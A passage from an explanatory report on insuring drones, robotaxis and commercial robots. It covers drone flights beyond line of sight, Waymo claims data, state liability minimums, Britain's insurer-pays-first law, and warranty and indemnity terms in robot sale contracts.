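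Both firms thought that well-managed flights beyond line of sight were not much riskier than flights within it. Global Aerospace said that location and safety management predict risk far better than whether the pilot can see the drone. This is plausible, since a pilot watching a distant drone can do little to stop it from hitting someone. But PwC gives no claim rates to support it, so it is only expert opinion.

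PwC used the insurers' views to argue for looser British rules. Those views are worth taking seriously because insurers lose money if they underestimate the risk, but insurers would also sell more policies if there were more flights. PwC's argument that British caution has not made flying safer is weaker. PwC found no deaths from commercial drones in any of the places it compared between 2022 and 2024. When deaths are this rare, strict and lenient rules can produce the same record for years even if one set of rules is considerably safer. PwC also acknowledges that countries report incidents inconsistently.

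PwC says that three years of data from Coverdrone, another British specialist, contain no payout for an injury or death, but its source for this is weak. It cites Coverdrone's annual posts about claims, and the 2024 post lists only the ten most common types, so a few injury claims could be missing. Coverdrone says that third-party liability, which includes injuries and property damage, entered the top ten for the first time in 2025, in tenth place. It doesn't give the number or severity of any injuries.

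The law firm Kennedys told Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) that the risk of claims was likely to rise significantly once flights beyond line of sight became routine. This may not contradict the insurers, because many more flights would produce more claims even if each flight were as safe as before. An insurer that charges by the flight or the hour would collect more premium to match, but one that charges a flat annual fee could lose money.

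The larger problem is that most of the evidence comes from flights in which the pilot could see the drone. PwC estimates that American commercial drones made about 22 million flights in a year without a death. By the rule of three, that excludes a death rate above about one in seven million flights. PwC's best example for delivery is Wing, which has made more than 300,000 deliveries in Australia with no recorded injuries. By the same rule, that excludes only an injury rate above about one in 100,000 deliveries, and only tens of thousands of those flights were over urban areas and out of the pilot's sight.

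Coverdrone attributes more than half of its claims to pilot error. Automation should prevent some of those, but a self-flying drone can make mistakes that a pilot would not. An underwriter therefore can't price insurance for an autonomous drone just by subtracting the pilot-error claims.

### Why Flock left the market

Flock had the flight data that other insurers wanted. DroneLife reported that Flock had assessed and priced more than half a million flights, and Insurance Times reported that it offered up to £50 million of public liability cover. Flock stopped issuing new drone policies in December 2021, according to Sonr's *Flock Ltd. overview*, and left drone insurance in 2022 to insure vehicle fleets.

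Matthew Day of the insurance broker Gallagher explained the decision in Aviation Week's *Early Dialog Critical To Develop AAM Insurance Models, Broker Says*. He said Britain had too few commercial drones to support the business, with perhaps a thousand trucks for every drone. If an insurer covers only 100 drones and five fail, the losses wipe out the premiums.

Insurers usually charge a percentage of a drone's value to cover damage to it, and The Droning Company gives 8% as an example. At a lower rate of 5%, premiums on 100 drones worth $10,000 each would total $50,000 a year. Five total losses in a year would cost the same amount, leaving nothing for salaries, software or profit.

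Even if the price is right, an insurer that covers only a few drones can have a year in which claims use up all its premiums. Suppose it insures 100 drones of equal value, each with a 3% chance of being destroyed during the year, and expects to spend 60% of its premiums on claims. Five losses would use up the premiums, and the chance of five or more is about 18%. With 10,000 drones on the same terms, the insurer would expect 300 losses, and the chance of reaching the 500 that would use up its premiums would be negligible unless one cause, such as a bad software update, destroyed many at once.

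An insurer with good data may still leave a small market. Verifly, an American drone insurance app, said it would stop selling policies in March 2023, according to DroneDJ. SkyWatch and the established aviation insurers remained, so operators could still find cover. But with only a few sellers, each departure matters more, and an operator may lose its insurance for reasons unrelated to its safety record.

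Day advised developers to talk to insurers early, because insurers who don't know what is going on will assume the worst. A warehouse robot company could share its logs with insurers before it needs a policy, though it would still have to find one willing to enter a market with so few robots.

### Getting permission to fly out of sight

Regulators have had to judge the same flights with the same shortage of evidence. In the United States, operators that want to fly drones out of the pilot's sight must seek case-by-case FAA waivers or exemptions from Part 107, the rules that have covered commercial drones under 55 pounds since 2016. *Normalizing BVLOS (Beyond Visual Line of Sight)*, by two Global Aerospace underwriters (Turtola and Haarhuis, 2025), calls this process cumbersome and inconsistent. An insurer may therefore find that two operators with permission to fly out of sight have met quite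 different requirements.

SORA (Specific Operations Risk Assessment) makes the regulator's reasoning more systematic. The applicant first rates the ground risk, based on the drone's size and speed and how many people are below, and then the air risk, which is the chance of meeting a crewed aircraft. Precautions can lower both ratings. For example, a parachute reduces the harm from a fall, and flying at night may mean that fewer people are outside. The ratings place the flight in one of six levels, and higher levels require stronger evidence about the drone's design and maintenance and the crew's training.

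Britain adopted its version of SORA in March 2025. Coverdrone's *UK SORA, BVLOS and Drone Insurance* describes what the CAA expects. An estimate of the population below the flight should state its data source, date and area, and allow for local factors. An applicant who argues that other aircraft almost never use a piece of airspace has to provide evidence about that location. An underwriter needs much of the same information and can ask for a copy of the application. The operator should tell the regulator and the insurer the same thing and fly as it described, because a flight outside the permission may affect a claim.

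PwC objects that SORA applications are expensive and that the CAA still judges precautions case by case. It describes a drone delivery to offshore wind turbines, flown just out of the pilot's sight, which required an observer in a boat at £2,000 to £3,000 a day. The operator already had detailed data on nearby aircraft, and the boat put at risk a person who would otherwise have been on land. PwC would prefer standard conditions for common types of flight, which an operator could meet without having to build a new case. This would be quicker, but the CAA would have to choose conditions that were safe at every site where they might be used.

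The proposed Part 108, a general rule meant to replace most American waivers, would require manufacturers to declare that their drones meet industry standards accepted by the FAA. This process, called airworthiness acceptance, is less demanding than certifying a passenger aircraft because the FAA would rely much more on the manufacturer's own tests. The declaration would still be better evidence than an ordinary sales claim, since it would refer to specific standards and an insurer could ask for the test results.

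Congress gave the FAA until 7 December 2026 to issue the final rule. The agency missed the deadline, and on 8 December the rule was still under review at the White House, where it had been since July (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). One disputed provision would make some crewed aircraft give way to drones if the aircraft do not broadcast their position. Ryan also reported that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had found gaps in the FAA's planning for preventing collisions between drones and crewed aircraft.

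Part 108 would also change what underwriters need to ask. It would make the operating company responsible for each flight, with a supervisor in charge of safety and a coordinator monitoring the drones. Neither would need a traditional pilot's certificate. Turtola and Haarhuis expect the clearer roles and compulsory procedures to make operators easier to insure. But underwriters have relied heavily on pilots' licences and hours, which would be of little use in judging a fleet that flies itself. They would need to know how many drones each coordinator monitors and what the software does when a drone loses contact.

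## Insuring self-driving cars

Car insurers have far more claims data than drone insurers, but nearly all of it comes from human drivers. A robotaxi has no driver, so insurers can't use a driver's age or speeding tickets to help set the premium.

Some factors that insurers use for human drivers still apply to self-driving cars. Busy streets produce more crashes than quiet ones whoever is driving, and insurers have begun to price robotaxis by the mile, according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026). Underwriters also have to consider factors that never mattered for human drivers. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Autonomous Vehicles Hit Bumps in the Road* mentions cars that stop operating during blackouts or fog, and loss data that may come from software the cars no longer run.

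Human drivers differ, so one bad driver usually costs an insurer money on one policy. The cars in a fleet of 3,000 robotaxis all run the same software, so if it misreads a certain kind of junction, every car will misread it.

### Who is at fault

In most US states, crash victims claim against the careless driver, or against the manufacturer if a fault in the vehicle caused the crash. Covington's *Insurance for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) calls this system a somewhat awkward fit for self-driving cars. The injured person may have to show that the software was defective, which is much harder than showing that a driver ran a red light.

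In *Automated Vehicles* (2025), the law firm Clyde & Co expects liability to shift from drivers to manufacturers and their suppliers. These companies' commercial policies have higher limits than a private driver's, so insurers have more to lose. If the law also requires a person to supervise the car, the victim may sue both the supervisor and the manufacturer, and several insurers then have to agree on how much each pays. For a privately owned car that drives itself only some of the time, the first question is whether the person or the car was driving. Axios reported that insurers are considering policies that separate the driver's liability from the vehicle's.

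Awards against manufacturers can be very large. Clyde & Co cite a Florida case in which a jury awarded $329 million over a Tesla crash. A person was at the wheel using Tesla's driver assistance, so the case is little evidence of how often driverless cars crash, but it shows how much one death can cost when the defendant is a large company.

### Getting the logs

A self-driving car's logs record much of what its sensors detected and how it drove before a crash. NAMIC, a trade association for American insurers, says there is no clear legal framework for who owns this data or who can access it. The insurer of a robotaxi fleet can make access to the logs a condition of cover. The policy should specify what the operator must hand over and how quickly, because after a serious crash the operator's lawyers may want to release as little as possible.

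The insurer of another car in the crash is in a weaker position because it has no contract with the robotaxi company. It can ask for the logs, look for the crash in federal reports, or sue and try to get the logs through the court. In Britain, Pete Allchorne of the law firm DAC Beachcroft has advised insurers to avoid requests that go beyond core data sets if possible (Allchorne (2026), in *What data will insurers need to handle automated vehicle claims?*). A short standard list is quicker to supply and reveals less about passengers, but explaining an unusual crash may require data that isn't on the list.

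Regulatory approval does not necessarily help insurers judge safety. The Netherlands approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving system in 2026 and urged the rest of the EU to adopt it, but European regulators kept the safety data secret under pressure from Tesla, as Kirkham and Mannes (2026) reported in *Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data Secret*. An insurer covering those cars therefore cannot check the evidence behind the approval.

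Without logs, a claims handler has to rely on police reports, photographs, witnesses and the damage. These often show which car hit which, but rarely why the software braked, so the insurer may pay a claim it could have defended or fail to recover money from a manufacturer that was at fault.

Missing data also affects the price. Washington (2026) reports in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* that NAMIC wants credible figures on the frequency, cost and causes of claims, and on repair costs, before insurers rate automated miles differently from human ones. Repair costs matter because a minor bump can destroy an expensive sensor, so a fleet that crashes less often than human drivers could still cost more per crash.

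### What Waymo's first claims showed

The best published evidence of this kind comes from Swiss Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, working with Waymo. In *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?*, Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues counted liability claims over 25.3 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with nobody in the driver's seat. They compared these with Swiss Re's data on human drivers, which covered about 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles. They matched the two by zip code to compare Waymo with people driving in the same areas.

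| Type of claim | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | 78 | 88% | 78% to 95% |
| Injury | 2 | 26 | 92% | 72% to 99% |

The last column allows for luck. Suppose that Waymo's true injury claim rate would produce an average of λ claims over this distance. If claims occur independently, the actual number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. The upper end of the 95% range is the λ at which there would be only a 2.5% chance of seeing two claims or fewer:

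e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2) = 0.025

The solution is about 7.2. The lower end, about 0.24, is the λ that gives a 2.5% chance of two or more claims. Dividing both by the 26 expected claims gives 28% and 1% of the human rate, or a reduction of between 72% and 99%. This calculation treats the human rate as fixed because it comes from so many claims that its sampling error hardly matters.

The study is strong evidence that Waymo's cars produced far fewer injury claims than human drivers, but weak evidence of the exact size of the reduction. An underwriter who set a price based on 8% of the human injury rate could be charging less than a third of the right price. When the researchers compared Waymo's cars with newer human-driven cars, from model years 2018 to 2021, they found slightly smaller reductions of 86% for property damage and 90% for injury.

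The result also depends on only two injury claims. Both were still open, so their eventual cost was unknown and either might have closed without a payment. Injured people often have two years or more to sue, so more claims could arrive after the count. Two more would have cut the estimated reduction from 92% to 85%, with a range from 61% to 96%. An earlier study by the same partners had found no injury claims over 3.8 million miles, a result Waymo describes as having "completely eliminated" them. The two later claims show why an insurer should not infer much from zero claims over so short a distance.

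Several of the authors worked for Waymo, which is a reason to have the study repeated independently, although Swiss Re supplied the data on human drivers and a reinsurer has a commercial interest in accurate numbers. A more basic limitation is that liability claims cover only crashes for which somebody tried to hold Waymo responsible. That is enough for Waymo's liability insurer, but a city deciding whether robotaxis make its streets safer also needs to know about other crashes.

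### Rare deaths and very large awards

The same 25.3 million miles provide almost no evidence about deaths. RAND's calculation uses a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, average drivers would cause about 0.28 deaths over the same distance and would have a 76% chance of causing none. By the rule of three, even a record with no deaths would exclude only rates above about 11 times the human rate.

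Deaths and severe injuries may account for most of an insurer's expected cost. A fleet that drives 10 million miles a year with the claim rates in the Swiss Re study would have about 0.8 injury claims and 3.6 property claims a year. If injury claims cost $50,000 on average and property claims $5,000, the expected loss is about $57,000 a year.

If the fleet also causes one $100 million award every billion miles, the expected loss rises by $1 million a year. One every 10 billion miles would add $100,000 a year, still more than all the ordinary claims together. The Swiss Re data are not enough to distinguish between these two rates. With a $5 million policy limit, the insurer's share of the added expected loss would be only $50,000 or $5,000 a year, but the operator would have to cover the other $95 million of such an award.

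Underwriters worry more about nuclear verdicts, which are exceptionally large jury awards, than about the number of crashes. Insurance Business' *Autonomous vehicle insurers fear nuclear verdicts despite safer roads* (2026) reports a leading underwriter's warning that lower injury rates may not reduce robotaxi liability losses in American courts. Insurtech Magazine (2023) made the same argument and added that driverless cars should also hit things at lower speeds because they brake sooner. That would reduce the injuries in a typical crash, but a jury might still punish a rich company severely for one death.

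### Waymo's record since then

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, more than ten times the distance in the Swiss Re study. Waymo has not listed a newer study of insurance claims, so the later evidence comes from crash data. The company reports 82% fewer crashes causing any injury than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death.

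The second figure is based on about three crashes, when at the human rate there would have been about 58. The same Poisson calculation gives a reduction of between 85% and 99%. This is much better evidence about severe crashes than anyone had in 2024, but it doesn't settle whether the death rate alone is lower. The company says it has too few miles for that, and its total is just short of even RAND's 275 million miles, a figure that assumes no deaths.

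Waymo's percentages need careful reading because they depend on the human drivers in each city as well as on its own cars.

| City | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

Waymo has a larger reduction in Atlanta than in Phoenix, but its cars have more injury crashes per mile in Atlanta. An underwriter setting a price per mile should use the second column.

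Most injury crashes don't become injury claims against Waymo. Over its whole record, Waymo has had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, about eight times the rate of injury claims in the Swiss Re study. The periods and definitions differ, but the types of crash explain much of the gap. Almost half of Waymo's injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions, in which another driver often hits the Waymo from behind. Waymo has only 48% fewer of these crashes than human drivers, compared with 96% fewer at intersections. A robotaxi that brakes unexpectedly may contribute to a crash even if the driver behind is legally at fault.

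The most useful check on Waymo's own analysis comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American car insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 1,692 federal crash records from July 2021 to December 2024, and removed duplicates to leave 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that happened off public roads, happened with the automation switched off, or were not real crashes. They read the descriptions of the remaining 736 to judge whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. This matters because human drivers leave about half of their crashes unreported, whereas robotaxi companies had to report even trivial contact until the rules changed in 2025.

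Only 64 driverless Waymo crashes passed this test over about 50 million miles, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had. Allowing for chance alone, the reduction is between about 59% and 75%. Some of the judgments were subjective, but each required at least two of the three researchers to agree, and when no two agreed, they settled it by discussion.

IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin (IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026)). The Austin sample is too small to mean much. The San Francisco figure is harder to reconcile with Waymo's 90% reduction, although IIHS included crashes without injuries and Waymo's figure did not. Waymo also adjusts the human benchmark to match where in the city its cars drive most, and raises the injury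 benchmark to account for crashes that people never report. Both adjustments are defensible, but an underwriter should ask how large the reduction would be without them.

Neither analysis covers every kind of driving. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where its cars drove into construction zones in 2026, and none of the cities gets much snow. Analysts also note that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Waymo pools miles from all its software versions because splitting them would leave too few crashes to analyse. This is reasonable for research, but the insurer is covering next year's software, which may perform differently.

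### Insurers know much less about other operators

Waymo's record is little help in judging another company's cars. Federal rules require every operator to report crashes, but not miles, and Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that only Waymo shares its mileage. A company that reports 50 crashes could be safer than one that reports 10 if it drove ten times as far. IIHS wants the government to make all companies disclose their miles, and Waymo supports this, but legislation has stalled in Congress.

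Teoh and colleagues judged that 35% of the reported crashes involving Cruise, the General Motors robotaxi company that later shut down, were serious enough for a police report. The figure for other companies' cars was 18% to 19%. Cruise's reported crashes were therefore more serious on average, but without its mileage, nobody outside the company could tell how often its cars crashed.

An insurer can privately ask a new operator for the missing mileage, but it still has to choose which group's claim rate to start from, as with drones. In the Swiss Re study, the injury claim rate for human drivers is 13 times Waymo's, so this choice could change the injury part of the price 13-fold. Waymo's rate is a poor starting point for a company with different sensors, software and testing. Even the human rate may be too low, since new software may drive worse than an average person.

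Underwriters have to price new driverless services before those services have much of a record. Motional, which Hyundai backs, began carrying paying passengers in driverless cars in Las Vegas through Uber's app on 2 December 2026, according to Roy and Sriram (2026) in *Hyundai-Backed Driverless Robotaxis Launch on Uber in Las Vegas*. The previous week, Insurance Journal reported in *Uber, Nuro to Start Driverless Testing of Lucid Robotaxis in Bay Area* (2026) that Uber had begun testing cars from Nuro and Lucid without a safety driver. Garlick explains in *Robotaxi incidents put autonomous vehicle risk models under pressure* that recent incidents have made some underwriters ask whether the available safety data can support early decisions about price and about how much money to set aside for claims.

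### How much cover the law requires

American states set very different minimums for liability insurance on self-driving vehicles. According to Smith (2026), in *State Requirements for Autonomous Vehicle Insurance*, 38 states had laws or other official rules on this insurance by July 2026. Of these, 19 required only what they require for an ordinary car. No state required more than $10 million.

| State | Activity | Minimum liability cover |
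|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Full operation | $25,000 per injured person, $50,000 for all injuries in a crash, $15,000 for property |
| Texas | Full operation | $30,000 per injured person, $60,000 for all injuries in a crash, $25,000 for property |
| Florida | On-demand service | $1 million, plus smaller required covers |
| Nevada | Robotaxi network | $1.5 million |
| California | Testing or approved operation | $5 million |
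| Massachusetts | Testing | $10 million of umbrella cover, on top of several other policies |

These are minimums, and a large operator may buy much more, but the law guarantees little protection. If a robotaxi in Austin injured someone and caused $2 million in damages, a policy at the Texas minimum would pay $30,000. The victim would have to recover the rest from the operator, which may be hopeless if the operator is a failing start-up.

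The amounts of cover that states require also don't follow risk closely. New Hampshire requires $5 million of cover to test a driverless car, but only the ordinary level of financial responsibility to deploy one. Legislators may reasonably expect a finished system to crash less often than a prototype, but a deployed fleet usually drives much further, and each victim's injuries cost the same. In a state with a low minimum, an underwriter has little power to keep a weak operator off the road, because another insurer can provide the required cover while risking only a small sum.

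### When the operator keeps the risk

Many states do not require an operator to buy insurance if it can prove in another way that it can pay claims. It can deposit money, buy a surety bond (another company's guarantee of payment), or self-insure by paying claims from its own funds. An operator that qualifies to self-insure does not have to convince an underwriter that its cars are safe.

Self-insurance makes most sense for a large fleet with frequent, modest claims. If the example fleet grew to 100 million miles a year, its ordinary claims would cost about $570,000. An insurer that aimed to spend 60% of premiums on claims would charge about $950,000, so the operator would save about $380,000 in an average year by paying the claims itself. The operator also knows its software better than any insurer, and may think the quoted price is too high.

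A $100 million award would bankrupt many start-ups, though a company as rich as Waymo's owner, Alphabet, could pay it. Operators commonly pay the first part of each loss themselves, perhaps $1 million, and buy excess insurance for anything above that. Paying the first part also reduces moral hazard, the weaker incentive to take care when someone else bears the loss.

A large operator can also set up a captive, an insurance company that mainly insures its owner. The captive collects premiums, holds capital and pays claims. Where the law requires a policy from a licensed insurer, the operator can pay one to issue the policy and pass most of the risk to the captive. This arrangement is called fronting. The licensed insurer must still pay claims if the captive cannot, so it usually demands collateral.

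A certificate of insurance may therefore name a well-known insurer that bears little of the risk. A site owner or city official should ask who pays the first $1 million of a loss, and whether an independent insurer or reinsurer covers losses above that with its own money. If the company's own insurer (a captive) buys reinsurance, the reinsurer may examine the cars and set conditions. Without reinsurance, the captive's coverage is no evidence that anyone outside the company thinks the cars are safe.

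### Britain makes the insurer pay first

Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, when an insured car that the government recognises as self-driving causes an accident while driving itself, the car's insurer must compensate anyone injured. Victims don't have to prove that the software was defective or the manufacturer careless. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was legally responsible.

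Suppose a self-driving car injures a cyclist and the damages are £200,000. The insurer pays the cyclist. If the logs show that the software failed to recognise the bicycle, the insurer claims the £200,000 from the manufacturer. If it cannot prove a defect, it bears the loss. If the cyclist was partly to blame, the law reduces the payment, as it would after a crash with a human driver.

The insurer can avoid paying only in limited cases. Its policy can exclude injuries to the policyholder that result from forbidden changes to the software, or from failing to install an update that the policyholder knew, or should have known, was critical to safety. But the insurer must still pay an injured bystander, then try to recover the money from the policyholder. The insurer also owes nothing to a person in charge of the car if the accident happened entirely because that person carelessly let it drive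 itself when it shouldn't have.

This arrangement is better for victims than the American one, at least when fault is hard to prove. It gives insurers a strong reason to settle data access before they cover a model, because a missing log can prevent them from recovering what they paid. The cover may also become more complicated. Insurance Business' *Autonomous vehicles are rewriting motor insurance* describes British robotaxi insurance moving towards layers, with ordinary motor liability at the core and other policies for risks that motor insurance fits badly.

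### Uber's policy for its partners

A robotaxi on a ride-hailing app may involve a software developer, a carmaker, a fleet owner and the app company. If each buys its own policy, a crash can lead to a dispute among four insurers. In March 2026 the insurance broker Marsh announced a programme for Uber that replaces the separate policies with one master policy (Marsh (2026)). The specialty insurer Apollo underwrites it through its ibott division. The policy covers liability up to a primary limit and provides excess cover above that.

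The programme is only for companies that supply self-driving vehicles to Uber's network. Marsh says they get "preferred rates" reflecting their safety performance. Apollo may have seen private records that support this, but most robotaxi companies have not published mileage that would let an outsider check it. The announcement doesn't give the prices, the limits or the conditions that a partner must meet.

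A new developer with 50 cars and no claims history might get a very high insurance quote on its own, or none at all. Through Uber, it could get both passengers and insurance. But Uber chooses its partners, and a developer that lost its partnership could lose both at once. Uber could therefore require a safety review, crash logs or a slower launch, and a small developer might have to agree even where the state requires none of these.

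Uber has reason to be careful because its own self-driving programme ended after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018. But it also wants more cars on its network, which could make it less demanding when it is short of them. Apollo is a second check because it loses money if it accepts bad operators. If Apollo raised its price or withdrew, many of Uber's partners would be affected at once.

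Uber has less power over companies that don't need it. A developer can buy its own insurance and offer rides through its own app, as Waymo does in several cities. A developer that joins Uber's master policy should check whether all partners share one coverage limit, because if they do, another company's crash could use up the cover it was relying on.

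## Writing the warranties, indemnities and service terms

An insurance policy covers only the losses that its policyholder has to bear, and the contract between a robot's buyer and seller decides who bears many of them. The logistics company that wants ten warehouse robots has to agree with the manufacturer on who repairs a robot that falls, who pays if it hurts someone, and when the company can send it back.

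Most such contracts are private, but Boston Dynamics publishes the standard terms for its four-legged inspection robot, Spot. The *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2020, version dated December 2025) show what a seller asks for before any negotiation. A customer buying one robot will probably have to accept terms like these, but a customer buying a hundred may be able to change them.

### What the seller promises

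A warranty is a contractual promise that a product has certain properties or will perform to a stated level. The logistics company would like a promise about results, such as how many bins the robots move per hour and how often they fall. The manufacturer would rather promise only that it built the robots properly, because it doesn't control the warehouse's floor, lighting or staff.

Boston Dynamics warrants Spot for 12 months, and parts that wear out for 90 days, against defects in material or workmanship that materially affect the robot's performance. Boston Dynamics chooses whether to repair or replace a defective robot. Buyers also accept that a balancing robot may fall because of its surroundings, and that such falls "are not considered Defects". That exclusion is fair to the seller if the robot slips on spilled oil, but falls are probably what the logistics company most wants the warranty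 to cover.

The two sides often compromise on a performance level that both can measure in agreed conditions. Suppose the manufacturer promises an average of no more than one fall per 500 hours. Ten robots that exactly meet this promise and work 16 hours a day would log 4,800 hours in a 30-day month and average about 10 falls. A penalty starting at 10 falls would be unfair because these robots would trigger it in about half of all months. If the penalty started at 16 falls, they would trigger it in only about 4% of months, while robots that fall twice as often would trigger it in about 80%.

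The seller also wants to limit where and how the customer uses the robot. Buyers void Spot's warranty if they operate it outside its specifications, open it, or have it repaired without Boston Dynamics' approval. The company's *Spot Terms and Conditions of Lease* (2023), by contrast, removes warranty cover only for defects that the forbidden use caused. A buyer should ask for the lease wording. It should also have the manufacturer inspect the site before signing and either list the ramp and the wet loading dock as permitted conditions or state that the robots must stay away from them.

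### Incidents, updates and logs

The logistics company wants to hear quickly about a dangerous fault at another customer's site. The manufacturer worries that incident reports will reach competitors or lawyers. Boston Dynamics' sale terms do not require it to warn other customers. As a reasonable compromise, the manufacturer could send prompt safety notices without naming the site, and each customer could report its own injuries and serious falls.

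Software updates cause a similar disagreement. The manufacturer wants to fix a bug on every robot at once, while the customer doesn't want updates to change how robots behave after they have passed its acceptance test. They can agree that urgent safety fixes go in immediately and that other updates come with notice, test results and a way to restore the old version.

Updates may also affect the customer's insurance. *具身智能机器人本体财产损失保险条款（互联网 2026 版）* (众安在线, 2026), the robot damage policy of the Chinese online insurer ZhongAn, excludes robots whose original factory system has been replaced or changed. The exclusion is probably aimed at tampering, but a customer should ask the insurer to confirm in writing that it doesn't apply to the manufacturer's own updates.

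Customers may need a machine's logs to get an insurance claim paid. The insurer ZhongAn asks for operation logs with a claim and can refuse to pay for any part of the loss it can't check because documents are missing. Under Knightscope's *Machine-as-a-Service Subscription Agreement*, the standard contract of a Californian maker of security robots, customers own the video and incident data and can download them for two weeks. Knightscope owns all other machine data and gives customers none of it, which protects its trade secrets. A manufacturer could keep ownership of the data but agree to preserve the logs after an accident and share them confidentially with the customer and its insurer.

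### Who pays when someone is hurt

The customer wants the manufacturer to indemnify it for any injury the robot causes, while the manufacturer wants to pay only for its own mistakes. Boston Dynamics covers injury claims from outsiders only if the harm was "caused exclusively by Defects". If a robot falls on a visiting driver because of both a bad joint and a wet floor, the company could refuse to pay. The customer must indemnify Boston Dynamics against other injury claims arising from the customer's use of the robot, except to the extent that Boston Dynamics was negligent or broke the law.

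A fairer division is for each side to pay in proportion to its fault. Standard contracts from an industry alliance in Hangzhou make manufacturers responsible for technical defects and users responsible for improper operation, according to TMTPost's *Chinese Insurers Roll Out Policies for Humanoid Robots*. This split is simple, but the parties still need a rule for accidents that have both causes or a cause nobody can establish.

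A liability cap limits how much one party can owe the other. Sellers want one because a single injury could cost more than their profit from a whole fleet. Boston Dynamics caps its liability to a buyer, including under its indemnity, at the price of the robot or the buyer's payments over the previous 12 months, whichever is higher. Its Spot robot cost just under $75,000 when online sales began, according to CBS News' *Dog-Like Robot 'Spot' From Boston Dynamics Now On Sale*. The buyer's indemnity to Boston Dynamics has no such cap.

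Suppose the logistics company pays $30,000 a year for each of its ten robots, and the contract caps the manufacturer's liability at one year's fees. A robot injures a visitor, who wins $2 million from the logistics company. Even if the indemnity applies in full, the manufacturer pays only $300,000, and the logistics company or its insurer must pay the other $1.7 million. If the logistics company has a $1 million policy with no deductible, it must pay the remaining $700,000 itself.

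Boston Dynamics' lease caps the manufacturer's liability at what the customer actually paid in the 12 months before the accident. If the logistics company paid $25,000 a month on such terms, the manufacturer would owe at most $50,000 for an accident after the second payment.

Buyers and sellers often agree on a higher cap for injuries, which may be the limit of the seller's insurance. If the chance of the $2 million judgment is one in 1,000 each year, raising the cap to cover it would cost the manufacturer an average of $1,700 a year. At one in 100, it would cost $17,000, or nearly 6% of the fees. A manufacturer that demands far more than this to raise the cap may know something worrying about its robots, or it may just be passing on its own insurer's price.

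Each side will want proof that the other has insurance. In *Chinese Insurers Move Into Robot Liability Market* (An, 2025), the founder of the Chinese company Deyi Robotics said that its overseas customers insist on insurance before they put its robots into use. Boston Dynamics requires customers who lease Spot to carry liability and property insurance throughout the lease, but its terms don't promise that the company carries any itself. The logistics company should ask for the manufacturer's insurance certificate and for notice if the policy ends.

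### Stopping and returning the robots

The customer wants to stop using and paying for a robot that seems dangerous, while the seller doesn't want to take robots back just because customers' plans have changed. Boston Dynamics lets a buyer return Spot in as-new condition within seven days for a 15% fee, or $11,250 on a $75,000 robot. That return period ends before a buyer could finish a two-week acceptance test.

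Under the lease, either side can withdraw if Boston Dynamics fails to repair or replace a defective robot within 30 days, but the customer owes rent in the meantime. As a compromise, the contract could let the customer stop the robots at any time and require the manufacturer to refund the fees for the time they were stopped if an investigation finds a fault.

The seller may also want the power to stop the robots. Boston Dynamics can disable some or all functions of its Spot robot if a buyer uses it as a weapon or for certain other forbidden purposes. A buyer should ask for warning where possible, since a robot that stops halfway across a busy aisle can be dangerous.

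### Why a warranty is evidence

Economists treat a warranty as a costly signal of reliability, because it costs more to honor on an unreliable machine. Suppose a reliable robot needs one $5,000 repair every two years on average and an unreliable one needs four a year. A full one-year warranty then costs the seller $2,500 on the reliable robot and $20,000 on the unreliable one. If buyers pay $10,000 more for a robot with the warranty, a seller gains $7,500 by offering it on the reliable robot but would lose $10,000 on the unreliable one.

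The buyer can therefore learn something from the offer even if it can't inspect the software. In this example, the offer signals reliability if the warranty adds between $2,500 and $20,000 to the price. Above $20,000, even the unreliable seller would offer it.

A warranty also puts the cost of failure on the manufacturer, which usually knows most about the robot and can fix a weak joint for all its customers by redesigning it once. But a full warranty creates moral hazard, since a warehouse that never pays for repairs has less reason to keep its floor dry. So it can make sense for the customer to pay part of each repair bill.

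### When the signal fails

A warranty costs the owners of a nearly bankrupt seller little. Suppose a start-up sells ten of the unreliable robots with warranties. It collects an extra $100,000 at once and expects $200,000 of repairs over the year. If the company has almost no other money, its owners can keep it running on the extra income for a few months, then let it fail when the repair bills arrive.

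A buyer dealing with such a company can ask for a bank guarantee, or pay monthly so that it can stop paying if the repairs stop. An insurer can also back the promise, as some now do for the performance of AI software. In Beijing, the large Chinese insurer PICC and two partners agreed to cover breakdowns in a batch of leased wheeled robots after the manufacturer's warranty ends (阿尔法工场, 2026, *人保财险北京市分公司牵头落地北京智能机器人共保体全市首单*). If the manufacturer fails, the insurers' promise is more likely to be kept than the manufacturer's own. But unless the insurers charge more to cover less reliable models, their promise is weaker evidence of the robots' quality, because the manufacturer doesn't pay for those breakdowns.

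The signal also fails if the warranty doesn't cover ordinary use. Suppose 90% of the repairs in the earlier example follow falls, which the warranty excludes. The unreliable seller's cost drops from $20,000 to $2,000, so it can profit from offering the same warranty as the reliable seller. A buyer should list the five most likely ways for the robot to break and check whether the warranty covers each one.

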